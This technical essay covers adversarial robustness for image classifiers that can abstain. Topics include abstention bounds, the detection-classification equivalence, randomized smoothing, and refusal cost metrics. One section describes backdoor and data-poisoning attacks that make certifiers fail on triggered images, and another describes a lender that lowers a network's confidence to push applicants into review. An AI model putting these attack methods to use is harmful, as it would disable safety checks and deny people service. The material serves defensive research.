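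If a classifier can't abstain, then however it divides feature space among two or more classes, this attacker succeeds with probability close to one half on nearly all images of at least one class. This is because in a ball so large that all the data lie near its centre, some class covers at most half of the volume. A random point in the ball has at least an even chance of lying outside that class, and the attacker can reach such a point by going far enough in a random direction. Separating the classes more widely doesn't help, since every distant point must still be assigned to some class.

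A classifier that may answer "don't know" can leave distant points unclassified. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule: find the closest training example in feature space, return its class if it is within a distance τ, and otherwise abstain. The attacker now has to pass within τ of a training example from a wrong class. With m training examples, n features, an attack subspace of dimension k, and a distance r to the nearest training example of another class, the chance of this is at most

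m · ( cτ / ( r√(1 − k/n) ) )^(n − k)

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified and τ must be much smaller than r. If cτ/r were 0.5, with 50,000 training images, 512 features and a single attack direction, the bound would be about 10⁻¹⁴⁹. A random line in 512 dimensions almost never comes close to a given small ball.

Balcan and colleagues limit refusals of ordinary images when τ is small by assuming that balls of radius τ/2 cover most of each class, and that each ball is likely enough to contain a training example. A new image in a ball with a training example is within τ of that example, so the classifier labels it.

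Real features satisfy these assumptions only partly. On CIFAR-10, with features learned from labelled images and τ = 2, the nearest-neighbour rule had a robust error of 33.4% against a single random direction. Deleting training examples that were too close to examples of another class reduced the robust error to 4.8%, with the classifier abstaining on 3.3% of unmodified images and misclassifying 4.1%. With τ = 3 and a correspondingly stricter deletion rule, the robust error was 2.8%, but the classifier abstained on 10.6% of unmodified images. A linear classifier, which never abstains, had a robust error of 100% on the same kind of features.

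They choose the threshold that minimises robust error plus c′ times the abstention rate on unmodified images, where c′ is how bad a refusal is relative to an error. Of the two settings above, τ = 2 is better if c′ is more than about 0.27. If a developer considers a refusal a tenth as bad as an error, τ = 3 is better.

Abstaining helps a lot in this model, but the advantage depends on the attacker's direction being random. A real attacker chooses how to change the image and so partly controls where the features go. The impossibility result also relies on unlimited movement in feature space, so a classifier that always answers could still be robust when a norm limits the change to the image.

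### A detector at ε gives a classifier at ε/2

Abstention is worth much less when changes to the image are limited by a norm. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that a detector, which flags perturbed images instead of classifying them, can be turned into a classifier that always answers and scores at least as well on S(ε/2) as the detector does on T(ε).

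Suppose the detector's results on two images of different classes both count as successes. The images must be more than ε apart, because otherwise each would be an allowed perturbation of the other, and the detector's correct answer for one would be an error on a perturbed version of the other. Balls of radius ε/2 around the two images therefore don't overlap, so a classifier can give every point in each ball the class of the image at its center.

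For an incoming image z, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one on which the detector does not abstain, and returns the class the detector assigns to that image. If it finds none, it returns any class.

1. Suppose z is a perturbed version of x, at most ε/2 away, and the detector counts as a success at x.
2. The search region around z includes x, which the detector answers correctly, so the search finds at least one answer.
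3. Every image in the search region is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. At all of them, the detector gives the right answer or abstains.
4. The only answer the search can find is the right one.

The search may take impossibly long, as exact certification does for large networks. So the argument doesn't produce a usable classifier, and detection could still require less computation. But the new classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. A very high claimed score for a detector therefore implies that those data were enough for a classifier of that quality.

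This gives a quick test for claims that detection is easier. A claim of T = 90% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, far above the 73.71% of the RobustBench leader. The claim might be a breakthrough, but it would more likely be the result of a weak attack on the detector. Laidlaw and Feizi note that Carlini and Wagner had already shown that many proposed detectors are vulnerable to attacks that target the classifier and detector together. CARL passes the test easily because its T(8/255) is at most 64.4%, and 64.4% robust accuracy at 4/255 would be unremarkable.

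The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that always answers can be made to abstain unless its answer is the same everywhere within ε/2 of the image. If an image x passes this check with the right answer, no image z within ε of x can get a wrong one, because the original classifier answers correctly at the point halfway between them, which is within ε/2 of both. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline with γ = ε/2. So, ignoring computation, the best achievable T(ε) equals the best achievable S(ε/2).

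This measure shows a smaller benefit from trained abstain classes in the certified networks above. The network without an abstain class has 31.6% certified accuracy at 8/255. If it abstained whenever it lacked that certificate, its T(16/255) would be 31.6%. The network with several abstain classes has a standard accuracy of 33.8%, and its T(16/255) can't be higher than that because T requires a right answer on the unmodified image. Training the abstain classes therefore raised T(16/255) by at most 2.2 points.

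The conversion doesn't contradict Balcan and colleagues' result. Converting their nearest-neighbour rule would require searching along the attacker's line for the original image, and the classifier isn't given that line.

### The case for each rule

Al Makdah and colleagues defend the lenient rule on the grounds that abstaining is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one. Laidlaw and Feizi give the examples of a medical system that asks for further tests when an input looks suspicious, and a car that stops or hands over to a person. Strict robust accuracy scores both stopping the car and misreading a sign as zero. That is the wrong way to score a system when a fallback exists and has few drawbacks.

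The lenient rule counts refusing an unmodified photograph as a failure but refusing the same photograph with one pixel slightly brighter as a success, even though users can't see the difference and need an answer in both cases. Ordinary camera noise also changes pixel values, so some of the refusals counted as successes would happen with no attacker present. Chen and colleagues handle this better by counting refusals caused by very small changes as failures, though somebody has to set the threshold. The lenient rule also doesn't account for an attacker who wants the system to refuse.

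Comparing scores across the two rules is harder to defend than using either rule alone. A detector's T at 8/255 should be compared with a classifier's S at 4/255. A table that lists both at 8/255 gives the detector an advantage it can get just by abstaining near the decision boundary.

Reporting refusals separately avoids having to count them as successes or failures. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, do this in a test of randomized smoothing on medical insurance records, where the aim is to stop an observer from inferring a patient's age from the model's answer. A privacy score that rewarded refusals would be easy to game, because a system that never answered would protect privacy perfectly but be useless. At σ = 1.0, raising the number of noisy copies from 1,000 to 5,000 increased accuracy from 81.95% to 84.21% and cut abstention from 8.12% to 3.63%. They conclude that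 more copies improve both privacy and usefulness. If their accuracy figure counts a refusal as a miss, as is usual in smoothing, wrong answers rose from 9.9% to 12.2%. A hospital that can pass refused cases to a doctor might therefore prefer 1,000 copies, which also take less compute.

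## What does it cost if an attacker can force the classifier to abstain?

An attacker who can't make a smoothed classifier answer wrongly may still be able to stop it from answering. Cohen and colleagues warn that this can happen to PREDICT, which answers only when the vote among noisy copies of the image is clear. The attacker moves an image to a point just inside its certified radius, where the smoothed classifier g still predicts the right class but the vote is so close that PREDICT usually abstains.

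Security researchers distinguish integrity attacks, which change a system's output, from availability attacks, which make the system less usable. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow networks down, notes that these attacks may leave every prediction unchanged. Someone who monitors only accuracy may therefore miss them.

### A radius with a margin

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy without working it out: certify a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear lead. The formula follows from their proof. At distance d from the original image, the leading class keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) of the noisy copies. This stays at or above a chosen share q as long as

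d ≤ σ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q) ) = R − σΦ⁻¹(q)

where R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) is the ordinary certified radius. The margin σΦ⁻¹(q) is the same for every image.

For pA = 0.95 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.41. Keeping the leading class above 75% shrinks the radius to 0.24. In a two-class contest with 100 noisy copies, a class with a true share of 75% falls short of the 67 votes that PREDICT needs in about 2.8% of runs. (With more classes PREDICT abstains less often, because the other votes are split among several rivals.)

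More noisy copies allow a smaller margin for the same 2.8%:

| Noisy copies | Share the leading class must keep | Margin | Remaining radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 58% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The margin also grows in proportion to σ. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.50, it is 0.34 with 100 copies. An image then needs an ordinary radius of at least 0.84 (0.5 + 0.34) to resist both errors and forced abstentions at strength 0.5. Between 22% and 32% of the test images reach that radius, compared with a certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the margin is 0.03 and the share is about 42%, assuming the curve is linear between the published points.

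So a developer can remove most of the problem by running the network on a hundred times as many copies. Starting with 100 copies and drawing more only when the vote is close would take less computation (with the failure probability split between the two tests). But an attacker who can force close votes could then make the system do the extra computation on every image, the kind of attack the 2026 survey covers.

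### Requiring a certificate for every answer

Some systems answer only if they can certify the image they receive at radius ε, because nobody using the system sees the original image. The certificate guarantees that every image within ε of the received one gets the same prediction. If the attacker is limited to strength ε, that includes the original, so the attack hasn't changed the answer.

However, the attacker can move an image towards the decision boundary until it no longer has this certificate. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that limits how fast this can happen: a change δ alters Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Multiplying by σ shows that the radius shrinks by at most ‖δ‖, as it does for a GloRo net, so

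R(x + δ) ≥ R(x) − ‖δ‖ ≥ R(x) − ε

The system is guaranteed to answer under attack only if R(x) − ε is at least ε, so the original image must have a radius of at least 2ε. If the base classifier is linear, the attacker can force the system to abstain on any image with a smaller radius, but this may not always be possible for other networks.

For the σ = 0.50 classifier and ε = 0.5, the test images divide as follows:

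| Share of images | Original image | No attack | Any change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Right, radius at least 1.0 | Right answer | Right answer |
| 21% | Right, radius 0.5 to 1.0 | Right answer | Right answer or refusal |
| 23% | Right, radius below 0.5 | Refusal | Right answer or refusal |
| 34% | Wrong or no certificate | Wrong answer or refusal | No guarantee |

In the first three rows, the attacker can't cause a wrong answer, because the image would have to move by more than ε to gain a certificate for a wrong class. But the share of images with a guaranteed right answer is 22%, about half the certified accuracy of 43%. This calculation ignores sampling error, which would make the classifier abstain on some additional images close to the threshold.

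The 2ε requirement can also change which noise level is best. On ImageNet at ε = 0.5, the classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 49%, compared with 46% for the one with σ = 0.50. But with 100,000 copies, the σ = 0.25 classifier can't certify the required radius of 1.0, so it can't guarantee an answer under attack for any image, while the σ = 0.50 classifier can for 37% of images.

### Backdoors that disable the certifier

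*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies an attacker who interferes with training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular mark on the image, called the trigger. Most backdoors cause misclassification, but this one makes certification fail, so a system that requires a certificate abstains. The network keeps its usual accuracy and certificates on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

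The attacker may have direct access, for example as a supplier who trains the network and sells it, or indirect access, which only lets them add some misleading examples to the victim's training data. In both cases the attacker must later put the trigger on the images, perhaps as a sticker on a traffic sign. The trigger changes a few pixels by far more than ε, so the 2ε guarantee doesn't cover it.

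They tested this on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their measure, certified robustness, is the share of images with a certificate, whether the answer is right or wrong. Subtracting it from 100% gives the abstention rate. These results are for networks trained to be certifiable, with ε in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Dataset | Attacker's access | ε | Abstention, ordinary images | Abstention, with trigger |
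|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 0.01 | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| MNIST | Direct | 0.03 | 4.3% | 92.2% |
| MNIST | Direct | 0.05 | 5.9% | 100% |
| MNIST | 1% added training data | 0.02 | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% added training data | 0.01 | 26.5% | 67.8% |

In the direct attacks shown here, the network correctly classified 98.6% of images with the trigger, almost the same as for ordinary images. But at ε = 0.05, the system would always have abstained instead of returning the correct label.

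According to the paper's abstract, 1% of added data can lower certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, but that drop comes from the direct attack. For added data, the largest drop is 77 points in the main results and about 85 in a separate test of how much data the attacker needs.

In one case, MNIST at ε = 0.05, the attack on the training data hardly changed the abstention rate. The certifiable network abstained on 5.2% of images with the trigger when trained normally and on 6.4% after the attack. But the five attacked networks of this type, one for each ε, averaged only 8.8% accuracy on such images, so most of the certificates at ε = 0.05 must have been for wrong answers. The backdoor mainly caused certified mistakes, which are worse than abstentions for a user who relies on the certificate.

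The attack matters less for networks that are already hard to certify. For a larger GTSRB network at ε = 0.005, the certifier proved robustness for only 20% of ordinary images, and the trigger lowered this to 10%.

### The load on the fallback

The harm from all these refusals depends on what the system does next. Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into two kinds. One kind always gives an answer, but a poorer one, for example from a simpler network or hand-written rules. If a is the abstention rate, the average quality of the system's answers is

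(1 − a) · quality of the network + a · quality of the fallback

The other kind keeps the quality but costs more, such as a slower certifier or a human reviewer. The average cost per image is then

cost of the network + a · cost of the fallback

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an image. If the network takes 1 unit of time and a person takes 1,000, the average time per image is 51 units at an abstention rate of 5% and 901 units at 90%. An operator who hired enough reviewers for the 5% rate would need 18 times as many at 90%.

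They conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, since an attacker can trigger it at will. That capacity is expensive. If the fallback is a team of people, the team must be large enough to classify every image, so the network saves much less money.

### Defences

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors, and none worked well. One of them, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. For a normally trained MNIST network, removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised certified robustness on images with the trigger from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on clean images.

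The other two, Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection, did not detect the backdoor. Both look for signs that a trigger pushes images towards one particular class, and this trigger doesn't favour any class.

The paper called for provable protection against attacks on training, and the same three researchers later proposed a method in *FullCert* (2024). The method certifies a prediction against changes to both the training data and the image being classified, with certainty rather than high probability. It can't help a buyer whose supplier controls the training. Proving that a prediction stays the same also doesn't limit how often the system abstains, which Lorenz and colleagues had also asked for.

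The attacker may also be the system's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that trains its network to lower its confidence on a group of applicants the lender doesn't want. The network still predicts the right class for them, but its confidence is so low that it abstains, and the lender sends them through a long review instead of openly rejecting them.

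One proposed defence is an audit that compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on reference data. If the network is 60% confident about a group of applicants but classifies 95% of them correctly, something has lowered its confidence. A cryptographic proof shows that the scores come from the network in use without revealing its weights. The audit works only if the reference data includes the affected group, so it would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

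An attacker may also profit from choosing who receives the refused cases. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, study systems that send each case either to a network or to one of several experts. Small changes to the input can send cases to the wrong expert or overload one expert. An attacker working with an expert who charges per case can make money by steering extra cases to that expert.

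This attack needs no access to training. The defence SARD trains the rule that allocates cases against worst-case changes. Minimising SARD's training loss has been proved to lead towards the best allocation under attack, but the proof doesn't certify the allocation of any individual case.

### Pricing a refusal by the size of the change

Chen and colleagues propose that the penalty for a refusal should depend on how much the attacker had to change the image. They argue that a classifier ought to recognise a slightly altered image, so refusing it should carry nearly the same penalty as an error. A heavily altered image may be impossible to classify reliably, and refusing may then be the best option.

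They use two cost functions for refusing an image after a change of size r:

- The step cost is 1 if r ≤ sε and 0 otherwise, where s is a fraction between 0 and 1.
- The ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 for an unmodified image to 0 at full strength.

An image has a loss of 1 if any allowed change produces a wrong answer. Otherwise, its loss is the largest refusal penalty the attacker can cause, which is the penalty for the smallest change that makes the classifier refuse. If that change has size ε/2, the loss is 0 under a step penalty with s = 0.1, 0.25 under a ramp with t = 2, and 0.06 under a ramp with t = 4. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over the test set.

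Because the right penalty for abstaining depends on the application, Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of failure rates, with one rate for each fraction s from 0 to 1. An image counts as a failure at s if a change of size up to sε produces anything except the right answer, including an abstention, or if a change of size up to ε produces a wrong answer. The success rate is the lenient score T(ε) at s = 0 and the strict score S(ε) at s = 1. For any penalty that falls from 1 to 0 as the change grows, a user can calculate the total loss as a weighted average of the failure rates.

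They also prove when refusing helps in a two-class problem. Suppose a classifier refuses every image within δε of its decision boundary. Its failure rate at fraction s is at most the failure rate of the original classifier, which never refuses, at strength

max{ (s + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

With δ = 1/4 and s = 1/4, this is 0.75ε, so refusing gives a better guarantee than the original classifier's at ε. With δ still at 1/4 and s = 1, it is 1.25ε, which is a worse guarantee. With both equal to 1, it is 2ε, the same requirement as for a system that requires a certificate at ε.

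The table compares CPR, their defence that runs a short attack on each incoming image, with CCAT and with a network that refuses when its confidence is low. The first and last columns use the same kind of adversarial training. Lower losses are better:

| Dataset and ε | Refusal cost | Low-confidence refusal | CCAT | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Step, s = 0 | 0.060 | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Step, s = 0.1 | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.042 |
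| MNIST, 0.3 | Ramp, t = 2 | 0.075 | 0.945 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Step, s = 0 | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Step, s = 0.1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ramp, t = 2 | 0.503 | 0.984 | 0.438 |

CCAT's loss rises to 1 as soon as refusing slightly perturbed images is penalized, because an attacker can make it refuse almost every image with a tiny change. CPR has the lowest loss in every comparison in the paper except MNIST with the t = 2 ramp. That ramp still penalizes refusals a fair amount at medium perturbation strength, where CPR often refuses images that a well-trained MNIST network could have classified.

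On CIFAR-10, CPR has a total loss at least 12.8% lower than the best alternative for perturbations of size 8/255, and at least 7.3% lower for size 16/255. Its loss at 16/255 is still about 0.78, so most images remain vulnerable.

### When is it worth refusing a traffic sign?

Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to classify a speed limit sign and needs a person to step in. The person has to step in whether the attacker changed the pixels by 1/255 or 8/255, but a ramp with ε = 8/255 assigns no penalty to the refusal at 8/255. Penalising refusals by perturbation size is a good way to judge whether the classifier should have recognised the sign, but it is a poor measure of the harm an attacker can do by forcing refusals.

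A fixed cost c per refusal, as a fraction of the cost of an error, is better for that purpose. If W is the share of images on which the attacker can cause a wrong answer, and S the share on which the classifier is right whatever the attacker does, the loss is

W + c · (1 − S − W)

Suppose a sign classifier has the same figures as the σ = 0.50 classifier at ε = 0.5. If it always answers, S is at least 43% and W at most 57%, so its loss is at most 0.57. If it answers only when certified, S is at least 22% and W at most 34%, so its loss is at most 0.34 + 0.44c. Requiring a certificate therefore gives the better guarantee if c, the loss from a refusal relative to an error, is less than about 0.52.

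On a quiet road, where an attentive driver can read the sign and the car can continue, a refusal might be a tenth as bad as an error. The limit on the loss is then 0.38, well below the 0.57 for a classifier that always answers. If nobody is at the wheel and the car has to stop in fast traffic, a refusal might be 0.8 times as bad as an error, and the limit rises to 0.69. Always answering would then give a better guarantee, but that limit would still allow the car to misread 57% of signs under attack, which is too many for safe driving.

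Each refusal can also do more harm as the number of refusals rises. One remote operator might look after 50 cars if they rarely need help at the same time. A sticker on a busy road could make every passing car need help within minutes, and most would have to wait.
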